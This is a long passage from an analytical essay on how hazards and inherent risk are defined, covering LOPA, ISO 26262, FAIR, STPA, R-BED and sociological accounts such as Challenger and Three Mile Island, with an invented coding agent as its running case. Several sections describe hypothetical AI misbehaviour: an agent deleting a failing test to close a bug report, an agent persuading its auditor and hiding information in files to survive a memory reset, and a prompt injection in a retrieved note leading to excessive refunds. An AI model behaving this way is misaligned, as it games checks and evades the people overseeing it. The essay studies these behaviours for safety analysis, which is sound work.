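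The second mistake is double counting. Before a LOPA, engineers usually run a workshop to find what could go wrong. In the worksheet that Lundteigen describes, they estimate frequencies "considering the presence of existing barriers". If a team uses such an estimate as the starting frequency in the LOPA and then multiplies it by the same barriers' failure probabilities, it counts their protection twice. If the 0.1 in the example already allowed for the operator, the correct result would be 0.001 a year, ten times the figure the team reports.

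### What the "unprotected" system still has

Even the top row of the table leaves a good deal of protection in place. Nobody would rate the tank without its steel wall, for example, because it would then not be a tank. Walls are also stronger than normal use requires. According to Bridges and colleagues, some teams assume that a vessel will burst as soon as the pressure passes the point at which the relief valve should open. But manufacturers test vessels at 130% or 150% of that pressure, and a catastrophic rupture is unlikely below three or four times the maximum working pressure. Teams that ignore this margin unintentionally leave out a safeguard and overestimate the risk.

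Whether to leave out the ordinary control system is less clear. A boiler's thermostat keeps the water at the right temperature, but it also keeps the boiler from overheating. Johnson, in *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, a lecture slide from Glasgow University, summarises the rule as assessing the risk from the equipment under control (EUC) independently of countermeasures. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of the standard's fifth part, excludes only "designated" protective features and keeps the control system and human factors in the assessment. Under that wording, the thermostat is included because nobody designated it as protection.

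IEC also limits how much credit engineers can give ordinary controls. As Fowler explains, they may not claim that an ordinary control function fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years, unless they treat the control system as a safety system and meet the standard's requirements for one. Lundteigen's version of LOPA has a similar cap, under which ordinary controls can reduce the frequency by a factor of ten at most, and not at all if they caused the problem. This seems a sensible compromise, because real plants run with these controls, but unlimited credit would let a company avoid buying protection by overstating how reliable they are.

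The coding agent's entry leaves out isolation, monitoring and review, but it still assumes several unlisted protections, namely the servers' passwords and security patches, the nightly backups, and the refusals that the developer trained into the model. Passwords and patches belong in the baseline because they would be there with or without the agent. It is again harder to decide whether the refusals belong there.

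### Crediting the driver

Car makers have an explicit rule for one of these choices. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each dangerous malfunction on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 to S3, where S3 means injuries that could kill.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where E4 means that the relevant driving situation is common.
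- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that fewer than nine in ten drivers or other people involved could usually avoid the harm, and C1 means that at least 99 in 100 could.

The severity, exposure and controllability ratings together determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, or no level. Suppose a fault makes the power steering pull to one side on a main road. The crash could kill someone, so severity is S3, and cars spend much of their time on such roads, so exposure is E4. If the steering motor can overpower more than one driver in ten, controllability is C3 and the malfunction gets level D. A controllability rating of C2 would give level C. If the maker fits a weaker motor that almost any driver can resist, controllability improves to C1 and the level falls to B.

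"Without safeguards" here means that the engineers leave the steering system's own safety mechanisms out of the rating, including any that the maker carried over from an earlier model, but still assume that a competent adult is holding the wheel. If the same weak motor went into a car with nobody at the wheel, the engineers would presumably have to return to C3 and level D, even though the steering would be the same.

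Fowler also treats drivers as part of the ordinary control system, and he shows how easily people overlook what drivers contribute. British roads had 1,752 deaths in the year to June 2019, and he attributes about 1,450 of them at least partly to human error. That figure doesn't show how many lives automated cars would save, because it leaves out the many crashes that drivers prevent and that an automated car would also have to prevent. An assessor who leaves the driver out of the baseline therefore has to count the crashes the driver would have prevented.

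The coding agent's reviewer probably has too little control to count as part of the baseline the way a driver does, though the company might argue otherwise. A driver holds the wheel the whole time and feels the car pull within a second or so, while the reviewer sees only the changes the agent proposes, after it has run its commands. If the company wants to count her anyway, it can use the controllability scale and ask what share of reviewers would usually stop the harm in time.

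### The objection that "no controls" is undefined

Many organisations define inherent risk as the risk in the absence of controls. Jack Jones created Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for estimating cyber risk in money. He and others in the FAIR school object that no such state exists. A company with no controls against data theft would have no passwords, no locks on its doors and no checks on the people it hires. Assessors instead remove a few controls they happen to have in mind and keep the rest, usually without saying which.

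The FAIR method calculates the frequency of losses by multiplying the frequency of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds, which depends on how the attacker's skill compares with the strength of the controls. With no controls, every attempt succeeds. The frequency of attempts also becomes guesswork, because attackers are more interested in an unprotected target. Nearly every scenario is then rated high risk, so the ratings don't help a company decide what to fix first.

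Naming the safeguards left out of a rating answers the objection that the state without safeguards is undefined. A rating that gives no credit for isolation, monitoring or review describes a system the company could easily build, whereas "no safeguards" does not describe any real system. In the notation for inherent risk, $R(m, d, S \setminus L)$, the assessor only has to list the omitted safeguards, $L$. Each row of the LOPA table does this, as does the ISO 26262 rule about the system's own safety mechanisms.

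Two companies with different lists still can't compare their ratings. A company may also have no data on how its agent behaves without the monitor, because it has always considered switching the monitor off too risky. It then has to estimate the risk by testing the agent in a copy of the system or arguing from similar cases. Fowler concedes that EUC risk can be hard to estimate for similar reasons. IEC 61508 lets engineers skip the estimate when they know the consequences, and set a tolerable rate for the dangerous event directly.

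Jones proposes redefining inherent risk as the risk with today's controls, and residual risk as what remains after the company adds more. This avoids having to imagine a company without locks, and it suits someone deciding what to buy next. But the baseline then changes whenever the company adds a control. In the invented coding agent example, once the company has both the monitor and review, its inherent risk by Jones's definition is 0.4% a year. A manager looking for savings could then conclude that the monitor is hardly worth paying for. If the baseline explicitly excluded both safeguards, it would still be the original 10%.

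### R-BED and the refund agent

In *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), a preprint dated November, Srivastava (2026) applies the approach to AI systems that can use tools. Srivastava defines inherent risk as the potential consequence of one route to harm, given what the system has authority to do and whom it can affect, before any deployment controls are credited. If the harm would be severe or irreversible, the route is "high-consequence", and no control can change that classification. Residual risk is what remains after tested controls are credited. Assessors must record it as an upper bound or state that they can't estimate it, and may never treat it as zero by default.

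The classification depends only on consequences, so the assessor doesn't have to guess how often an uncontrolled system would cause harm. This avoids much of Jones's objection. Srivastava also notes that attempts at misuse change with a system's controls, which is another reason to distrust such a guess.

His worked example, with invented figures, is a customer-support agent that can look up accounts and issue refunds. An excessive refund would do moderate harm, and the company could recover some of the money. Showing one customer's data to another would also do moderate harm, but nobody can undo it, so that route is high-consequence. In the first tests, instructions hidden in a retrieved note lead the agent to attempt an excessive refund in 3 of 20 cases. Testers then force 25 attempts at an excessive refund, and none goes through. The claim that the company can block such refunds stays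 unresolved, because 25 trials can only show that the true success rate of these attempts is probably below 13.7%, and the limit set beforehand was 10%.

The developer then adds a check on the server, outside the model. Independent reviewers force 60 more refund attempts, none of which succeeds, and the upper bound on the success rate falls to 6%. The model itself is no better than before, because the hidden instructions still get the agent to attempt a refund. A different server check blocks all 60 forced attempts to reveal another customer's data, which gives the same 6% bound. That route remains high-consequence, so the team that built the check can't be the only one to vouch for it, and the person who authorises the system must be separate from its business owner. Even after the retests, the agent gets only a pilot on 5% of support tickets, because there is no evidence yet from realistic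 use.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) combines likelihood, impact, context and residual risk into one composite score for an AI system, whereas Srivastava refuses to calculate such a score. A single score makes ranking easier, but when it falls, a manager has to look at its components to learn whether the system became less dangerous or someone added a safeguard. Srivastava also acknowledges that nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions.

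R-BED's list of exclusions leaves trained refusals in the baseline, because Srivastava defines a deployment control as a mechanism outside the model's own judgment. He also rates inherent risk under the system's intended authority, which for the refund agent stops at a set amount enforced by a server check. If the assessor gives that check no credit, it is unclear whether she should assume refunds up to the limit or of any size.

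If the coding agent wipes a server that the company backs up every night, the loss is mostly reversible, but only because of the backups. Srivastava counts recovery as a type of control, so the company should ignore the backups when it classifies the hazard and rate a wiped server as high-consequence.

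## The view that a hazard is a state of the whole controlled system

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, includes the coding agent, the monitor and the reviewer in her analysis from the start, and asks what conditions they must jointly prevent. An assessor who gives the safeguards no credit instead describes the company without them and adds them back later. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as "a system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's environment. On this definition, a hazard arises when the company as a whole gets into a condition it should never be in, for example when its servers accept commands that nobody could stop. The model's skill at intrusion and its credentials are not hazards.

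### States that designers can prevent

Leveson and Thomas separate hazards from losses because designers have more control over hazards. Whether a radioactive release from a power plant kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest town is. Engineers can't control the wind and may have no say over where the town is, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. Because the definition assumes worst-case surroundings, the plant's owner can't dismiss the hazard by arguing that the wind usually blows out to sea.

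A hazard also has to be a state that nobody wants the system to enter. "Aircraft in flight" could lead to a loss, but it isn't a hazard because airlines need their aircraft to fly. It is a hazard for two aircraft to be closer together than the minimum separation, even if they haven't touched. "Brake failure" isn't a hazard because it describes a component and is only one possible cause of a dangerous state.

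The register entry about the model's skill fails these criteria because it describes a component, and because the company wants some of that skill. "The agent holds access that nobody is watching" fits better. As with the two aircraft, no harm has occurred, but a safety margin has been lost. A strict reader of the handbook would still object that this entry mentions the agent, and might prefer "the servers accept commands that nobody can see and stop".

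Leveson doesn't always keep to the definition herself. *Safety-III*, her 2026 paper on healthcare, gives hospital-acquired infections and wrong-site surgery as examples of hazards, though a patient who has suffered either has already been harmed.

### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson looks at the whole system mainly because accidents can happen when no component has failed. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft touched the ground. Sensors in the legs detected touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software requirements didn't mention it, perhaps because the software wasn't supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. The programmers had started it early to even out the processor's workload. The software treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines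 40 metres above the surface.

A less serious example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Once the ferries sailed, the devices disabled the cars, and nobody could drive them off at the other end. The devices and the ferries were working properly.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It gives commands, receives feedback, and acts on a "process model", its representation of what it controls. The process model in the lander's software was wrong about where the spacecraft was, so the software gave a command that would have been right on the ground.

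Unlike reliability, safety in this sense depends on context. Leveson's example is a gun that someone fires in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is more dangerous in the mall.

### STPA on the coding agent

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies this model before an accident happens. The company with the coding agent would begin by asking everyone with a stake in the system what they can't accept losing. Ladkin explains in a commentary on Leveson's definitions that people have to stipulate what counts as a loss. Losses can include reputation or private data, so the list can be broader than Guide 51's definition of harm. Suppose the company settles on an outage (L-1), stolen source code (L-2) and exposure of customers' records (L-3).

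It then lists hazards and links each to the losses it could cause:

- H-1: The servers run code or commands that destroy data or stop a service (L-1).
- H-2: Source code or customer records leave the company's control (L-2, L-3).
- H-3: The servers accept commands that nobody can see and stop (L-1, L-2, L-3).

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H-3, the constraint is that someone must be able to see and stop any command. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later.

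Next, the company draws the control structure, a diagram in which command arrows point down and feedback arrows point up. The engineer who reviews code is above the agent, which is above the servers. A colleague on call receives the monitor's alerts and can suspend the agent's credentials. A command arrow shows only that someone can send a command, not that the recipient will carry it out.

The diagram shows that stopping the agent depends on the colleague on call, because the engineer never sees the agent's commands and the monitor can only raise an alert. If that colleague isn't authorized to suspend the credentials on a Sunday, the feedback goes to someone who can't act on it. Leveson and Thomas include this among the flaws that drawing the diagram can make "painfully obvious".

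The company then asks how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas list four ways: a controller may fail to give a command, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for too short or too long. They call this list provably complete, but it covers only the categories, and the company still has to think of the circumstances that make a command dangerous.

| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
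|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer rejects a code change | She approves a change that deletes customer records | She rejects an urgent security fix | She rejects a harmful change after it has gone live | Does not apply |
| Colleague suspends the agent's credentials | The agent keeps its access while wiping a server | The agent loses access halfway through a database repair | The suspension comes after the records have left | The agent regains access before anyone knows what went wrong |

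Missing, mistaken and late review have separate entries here, and each entry is linked to a hazard. A layer of protection analysis would usually represent the engineer as one failure rate that the company multiplies in at the end. That rate wouldn't distinguish an engineer who misses a bad change from one who catches it an hour too late, and these problems need different remedies.

Entries stay in the table even if another safeguard might prevent the harm. In the handbook's main example, an automatic controller applies an aircraft's brakes on landing. Its failure to brake stays in the table although the pilots can brake by hand, because in the worst case manual braking fails too. Leveson is close here to people who rate hazards with safeguards left out, because she doesn't assume that safeguards work, even though she includes them in her description of the system.

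### Why a supervisor gets it wrong

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a good command would have no effect. A controller may break down, follow a bad procedure, receive a bad instruction from another controller, or work from false information. The aircraft's brake controller, for instance, may not brake because it wrongly registers the aircraft as stopped when wheel speeds briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working.

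The night when the coding agent's monitor crashed for six hours fits this pattern. The colleague on call received no alerts and assumed nothing was wrong. Making the credentials lapse whenever the monitor stops reporting would deal with this. In a different scenario, the colleague suspends the credentials, but the command doesn't stop the agent because the servers keep existing sessions open. Training the colleague to respond faster wouldn't help in that case.

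Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, traces similar mistakes through a military command. In April 1994, US Air Force fighters shot down US Army helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The official summary blamed the fighter pilots for misidentifying the helicopters and the crew of a radar plane for not intervening, among other failures. Leveson asks why those higher in the command thought everything was under control.

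The commander often flew as a passenger on the helicopters, and from what he saw on board he believed that the radar crew was tracking them. He also attended the briefings of an F-16 squadron that had the helicopters' flight times, and assumed that every squadron had them. But the F-16 staff had collected the times themselves, and the F-15 squadron across the street, whose pilots later fired on the helicopters, had not. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them, but nothing changed. Because the operation had run for over three years without an accident, an assessor could have cited a good safety record to support counting the radar crew as a safeguard.

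### What the method has found in AI systems

Several researchers have proposed using STPA on AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, credits Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) with making the case for it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite the same paper for a wider shift in safety engineering towards studying how people and organisations develop a system as well as the technology. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) used case studies which, as Mylius reports, showed how unsafe commands could lead to losses in AI systems with narrow purposes. Khlaaf, who prefers to assess one use of a model at a time, also suggested STPA for behaviour that emerges when parts of a system interact.

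Mylius analyses a more general agent in an imaginary deployment much like the coding agent's. An AI company uses the agent for research on its own secret code but doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent both check the agent's work. A human auditor inspects anything suspicious, and a safety team can shut the agent down. The scenario comes from an earlier sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Mylius draws the boundary around the whole company, with the internet outside, and follows one of six losses (stolen intellectual property) and one of 18 hazards (the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders).

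In the analysis, the human audit can go wrong in four ways. The software may fail to request an audit of suspicious work, or request it after the work has run. The auditor may approve something malicious. An audit may stay open so long that other work piles up behind it.

Mylius then traces four unsafe commands from different parts of the system back to their causes:

- The safety team notices an attempted theft but delays the shutdown, because the company wants the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
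- A reset of the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nothing checks that the reset worked.
- The agent persuades the auditor that suspicious work is fine.
- The agent stores information in files it may legitimately use, so that it survives a reset.

A test of the model's capabilities would probably reveal none of the causes in the first two cases. The third case requires both a person who can be swayed and a channel for the agent to reach them, so an assessor who studied the agent and the auditor separately might well miss it.

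This is a good demonstration that the method can be used on an AI agent, but weaker evidence that it works better than other methods. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and that the safety case sketch he compares his results with was not meant to be exhaustive. Nobody analysed the same company with another method. The company is imaginary, and Mylius recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

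His hazard list also departs from the handbook. It is nearly twice the suggested length, and the four hazards he prints all name the agent, which is a component of the system. "LLM agent transmits sensitive data to external entities" therefore doesn't cover a researcher who emails the same data out because the agent suggested it, whereas "sensitive data leaves the company" does.

Leveson and Thomas make a stronger claim about STPA in general, that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, and cost much less. They helped develop the method, though, and for details they refer readers to MIT's own STPA workshops. Mylius cites a pilot at Google that was about keeping its services running, not about AI. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

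### Moving the boundary

The most obvious objection to this view is that the hazards depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas accept that a system is "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and advise drawing the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over. But the company with the coding agent didn't train the model, though it can choose which model to buy, so it could draw the boundary either way. If it leaves the model outside, it has to assume the worst about the model, including that the trained refusals fail. If it puts the model inside, the refusals become one more control to analyse. The model's developer would draw a different boundary, with the company's servers in the environment.

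The worst-case rule largely prevents a company from shortening its list of hazards by drawing a small boundary. If the company treats an on-call service run by a contractor as outside its system, it must assume that nobody answers its calls. Outsiders' losses also still count, because, as Ladkin notes, Leveson's definition of an accident doesn't mention the boundary.

The advice about control is easier to abuse. A company that buys an agent it can't switch off controls fewer states, so it might claim to have fewer hazards. The best response is to start the analysis before the purchase, while the company can still refuse the deal. Leveson and Thomas already recommend starting before anyone has chosen the safeguards.

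### Doing without probabilities

STPA doesn't estimate how likely anything is. Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities make sense only for things that fail in a stable random pattern, which many mechanical parts do but software and people don't. They also mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

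The company still has to decide how much to spend on review and when to stop adding safeguards. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking findings by the losses they could lead to. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best guide available when harms are severe and data are scarce. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on complex systems, concedes that analysts usually can't predict every accident scenario, but argues that they can prevent whole classes of accident by analysing hazards. For example, if the company removes the agent's access to customer records, it blocks even those thefts by that route that nobody had foreseen.

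These replies help the company decide where to start, but not when it has done enough. Ranking by loss gives two causes of the same outage equal priority, even if one needs a rare coincidence and the other could happen every weekend. The claim that people can't be measured also seems too strong. The company could plant bad changes and measure how often the engineer catches them. That rate might change if her workload doubled or the agent began writing more persuasive explanations, but it would be better than nothing. The company could use STPA to choose which of these conditions to test.

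### One model in two deployments

If a second company ran the same model without credentials, say to answer staff questions about holiday allowances, its list would not include H-1 or H-3. This is sensible for the two companies but awkward for a regulator who wants a rule about the model, because on this view the model by itself has no hazards.

A regulator could make rules for the companies that deploy models, since those companies control the conditions that matter. But the developer has to decide whether to release the model before it knows about most of them. Mylius suggests that STPA can help by showing where a safeguard depends on a limit on the model's capabilities. For instance, if the monitor is a weaker model than the agent, the company is assuming that the agent isn't skilled enough to do damage in ways the monitor can't follow. That assumption could become a capability threshold,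 but the threshold would be based on one deployment, and a company with a better monitor would need a different one.

In STPA, the control structure can also include developers and regulators. Releasing a model is then a command, which a developer can give too early, perhaps before anyone has a way to report problems. A regulator could address this with a rule about how developers release and supervise models. A model's test score could be only part of that rule.

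### Is a badly specified goal a hazard?

Goal misspecification occurs when developers give a system a goal that differs from what they wanted. Feakins and colleagues call it a well-established hazard, but ask when it counts as one. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only once it causes billions of dollars of damage, or once someone could foresee a certain number of deaths. They also ask whether it is a hazard only in a system that is also superintelligent and "intentionally scheming" (deliberately deceiving people about its aims), and who should decide. They leave these questions open.

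Part of the difficulty is that their question refers sometimes to hazards and sometimes to hazardous events. Under Guide 51's definitions, which Feakins and colleagues adopt, a badly specified goal can be a source of harm even in a system of ordinary ability. Greater intelligence or scheming would raise the risk by making harm more likely or more severe.

On Leveson's definition, a badly specified goal is a cause of hazards and belongs in the loss scenarios as a flaw in how a controller makes decisions. Suppose the coding agent's developer trained it to close as many bug reports as possible. The agent deletes a test that keeps failing and closes the report. The engineer sees that the remaining tests pass and approves the change, and the service goes down the next day. The servers are running code that stops a service, which is H-1, even though the agent is neither superintelligent nor scheming.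 The analysis would need further scenarios for a scheming agent, because it might deliberately mislead the engineer about what it had done.

The question of who decides arises again when the company chooses which losses to count. If it counts only damage in the billions, the outage isn't a loss, and the analysis leaves out the deleted test.

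## The view that hazards are made by social relations

In the last entry in the coding agent's risk register, the company worried about an outage or stolen source code, while its customers worried that a machine they hadn't been told about could read their records. Leveson would settle such differences at the start by asking everyone with a stake which losses they can't accept. Some sociologists think the differences matter throughout the assessment, because what people list as a hazard depends on who they are and what they value. They also study how organisations come to believe that their safeguards work.

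There is good evidence that people choose which things to treat as hazards, and that a society's arrangements affect who gets hurt. Things may still be dangerous before anyone calls them hazards, though the slogan that society "constructs" hazards can suggest otherwise.

### An object, something of value and a link

For much of the twentieth century, American road safety campaigns blamed crashes mainly on bad drivers. In the 1960s Ralph Nader and other critics drew attention to the "second collision", in which the driver hits the inside of the car. A rigid steering column had always been able to crush a driver's chest, but carmakers had little reason to redesign it while the blame fell mostly on drivers. In 1966 Congress gave federal regulators the power to set vehicle safety standards.

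In *The Social Construction of Risk Objects* (1992), the sociologist of science Stephen Hilgartner argues that a risk has at least three elements: an object that people regard as the source of danger, a harm it might do, and a link by which the object would cause the harm. Somebody has to single out the object and then persuade others of the link. Opponents can resist at either step, as a carmaker does when it says that a steering column is harmless if people drive properly.

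*A relational theory of risk* (Boholm and Corvellec, 2011) builds on this account and divides risk into a risk object, an object at risk, and a relationship of risk that an observer draws between them. The object at risk is something the observer values. A farmer may see a neighbour's dog as a risk object and the sheep as the objects at risk, while the dog's owner may see the dog as the object at risk because the farmer has a gun.

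In *The role of valuation practices for risk identification*, Boholm and Corvellec (2015) later used the theory to analyse how officials had drawn up a hazard list for a planned railway line in western Sweden. Boholm attended all 23 planning meetings for one section of the line. At a meeting in March 2007, about 15 officials and consultants wrote down every risk they could think of on sticky notes and rated each one red, yellow or green. When somebody asked about risks the Rail Administration couldn't influence, such as heavy rain during building, an official answered that they should concentrate on what the planners could influence. Three weeks later the list had 125 entries.

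That was sensible advice for people with a budget and a deadline, and it resembles Leveson's advice to draw the system's boundary around what its designers have some control over. But it also meant that what belonged on the list depended partly on the Rail Administration's powers. The planners' form had a category for consequences to third parties, but the people who filled it in at the meeting all worked for the administration or its contractors.

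Von Scheve and Lange's *Risk entanglement and the social relationality of risk* (2023) applies the theory to cases in which at least two parties worry about the same risk object but have different things to protect. The coding agent is such a case, and a rating that averaged the company's worries with its customers' would not describe the position of either group.

### One party's risk is another's danger

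In *Risk*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann uses "risk" for harm that a decision could trigger and that people can attribute to whoever made the decision. He uses "danger" for harm that people attribute to something outside themselves, including other people's decisions. Guide 51 uses "risk" differently, to mean a combination of probability and severity.

In one of Luhmann's examples, getting wet was a danger before umbrellas existed. Now it is a risk that people take when they leave their umbrella at home, and those who bring one run the risk of leaving it behind somewhere. Once a safeguard exists, going without it becomes a decision for which others can hold a person responsible.

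Under this distinction, the coding agent is a risk to the company that chose to run it and a danger to customers who had no say. The model's developer also takes a risk by releasing the model, since a bad incident could cost the developer money and damage its reputation. Luhmann saw a growing gap between people who take part in decisions and those who only bear the consequences. Telling the customers about the agent would narrow the gap, because those who stayed would partly be making their own choice. The company could abuse this by burying the notice in its terms of service and then claiming that the customers had accepted the risk.

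After an accident, people often argue about whether it was a "risk" or a "danger" in Luhmann's sense. In *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, Iguchi calls this an attribution conflict and uses the idea to study the dispute over who or what caused the 2011 accident. TEPCO, the plant's owner, stressed that the tsunami had been larger than anyone had planned for, which makes the accident look like a danger from nature. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made because the owner and its regulators had known that the plant was vulnerable and had put off improvements.

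The article *Risk, Danger, and Trust* proposes amending Boholm and Corvellec's theory so that people who see an object as a threat exclude it only if they choose to distrust it. Some customers might well trust the company with the agent, but customers who have never heard of the agent can hardly make that choice.

### The same earthquake, different houses

An earthquake in an empty desert is not a disaster, and the same shaking can kill thousands of people in one town and very few in another. Disaster researchers usually conclude, as Radix's *Unnatural hazards* does, that a disaster isn't natural even when the hazard is, because whether a hazard becomes a disaster depends on vulnerability.

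*At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003) defines vulnerability as the characteristics of people and their situation that affect how well they can anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from a natural hazard. The book applies the word only to people. Buildings can be unsafe and slopes unstable, but these conditions matter because of who lives there and why. In the 1976 Guatemala earthquake, which a journalist called a "class-quake", slum dwellers in the capital and Mayan people in poor towns died at the highest rates. Middle-class families had stronger houses on safer ground and found it easier to recover.

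Moving people away from a hazard can take away something else they value. After the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, many working-class residents refused to move to the outskirts, because poor families often depend on living close to where they can earn money. In Boholm and Corvellec's terms, the planners and the residents had different objects at risk.

None of this requires a new definition of hazard. UNDRR, the UN's disaster agency, defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm, including social and economic disruption. The definition doesn't mention safeguards, and UNDRR defines vulnerability separately. The agency's examples blur this separation, because its technological hazards include dam failures, and when a dam is there to hold back floods, the hazard is the failure of a safeguard.

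### When safeguards cause accidents

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps came on as designed. But the operators saw pressure rising in one part of the system and cut back the pumps because they were afraid of overfilling it, and part of the core melted.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow called this kind of event a "normal accident". *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* argues that such accidents are bound to happen in some systems, however good the equipment and training. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone understands it. *Normal Accidents* adds that extra warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, the test of a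 new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

This is a problem for anyone who credits safeguards one by one. In the notation for risk, such an assessor assumes that adding a safeguard $s$ never makes matters worse:

$$R(m, d, S \cup \{s\}) \le R(m, d, S)$$

A safety feature can itself cause an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Fowler's formula includes the new risk that a safety function creates, but engineers can estimate that risk only for interactions they have thought of.

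*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), the source of the Fermi case, accepts Perrow's criticism of redundancy but argues that he is too pessimistic because he considers no other engineering remedy. Engineers can also make a system simpler or replace a dangerous material. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart so that they have time to correct a mistake. This seems right, and it supports the traditional practice in machine design, where engineers try to remove a hazard before adding guards. The argument helps less when the complexity is part of what the owner wants from the system.

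Perrow also noticed that people argue over how to classify an accident. Two months after Three Mile Island, Babcock and Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed a single faulty valve and operators who then broke procedure. Perrow counted several equipment failures and a major design error, and pointed out that the operators had done what some experts recommended. He thought owners preferred explanations like the company's because they limit owners' liability and suggest that owners can fix the problem.

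### How warning signs become acceptable

Babcock and Wilcox had received a warning. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the same type of pump, though the reactor was running at about 9% of capacity and came to no harm. An engineer who investigated wrote a memo saying the company should alert other plants. As Perrow tells it, the memo spent months moving between departments. When a colleague finally met the responsible manager at the water cooler, the manager said something like "no problem" and hurried off, and the colleague couldn't tell which problem he meant. The manager later insisted that communication had not failed and the matter had been a low priority. Perrow agrees. American utilities were sending regulators about 2,000 event reports a year, and which ones mattered became clear only in hindsight.

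Barry Turner, a British sociologist, had already described this pattern in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He argued that disasters have an incubation period, during which events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about its hazards build up without anyone noticing or understanding them. One of his cases was Aberfan, a Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Coal officials were used to thinking of danger as underground. Local people had complained about the heap for years, but the officials didn't regard them as experts.

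Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) follows one such belief through nine years of engineering records. The space shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The design allowed for no damage to the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned away about a twentieth of an inch of a ring roughly a quarter of an inch thick. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, found in tests that a ring with a much deeper cut would still seal. Since there was also a second ring behind it, they judged the damage acceptable.

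Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. Each acceptance became a precedent for the next, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to find managers breaking rules under pressure to launch, but mostly found people following the rules.

Some of those rules covered which safeguards could be credited. NASA used "Criticality 1" for a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle and "1R" if a backup might prevent that. In December 1982 it moved the joint from 1R to 1, because the metal flexed at ignition and the second ring might not seal. Under the rules, nobody could now credit the second ring. NASA then issued a waiver so that flights could continue, and many engineers went on treating the ring as a working backup. Dulac and colleagues report that the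 shuttle programme had more than 3,000 waivers for just over 4,000 parts in these two categories.

The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, forecasters predicted temperatures well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the joint temperature on the coldest previous flight, when gas had leaked past an O-ring. NASA managers objected that the evidence was weak, because gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The joint failed the next morning, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

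The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The presidential commission that investigated later compared all earlier flights, including those without damage. All four flights below 65°F (18°C) had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. But before the launch, NASA's managers were in effect asking the engineers to prove that it was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

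### How anyone could know that a failure is rare

The Challenger engineers had evidence that they misjudged. John Downer, a sociologist who studies aviation, asks what happens when nobody could have enough evidence. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a critical aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose that failures occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a billion, testers would need

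$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^{-9}} \approx 3 \text{ billion hours}$$

without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to get there.

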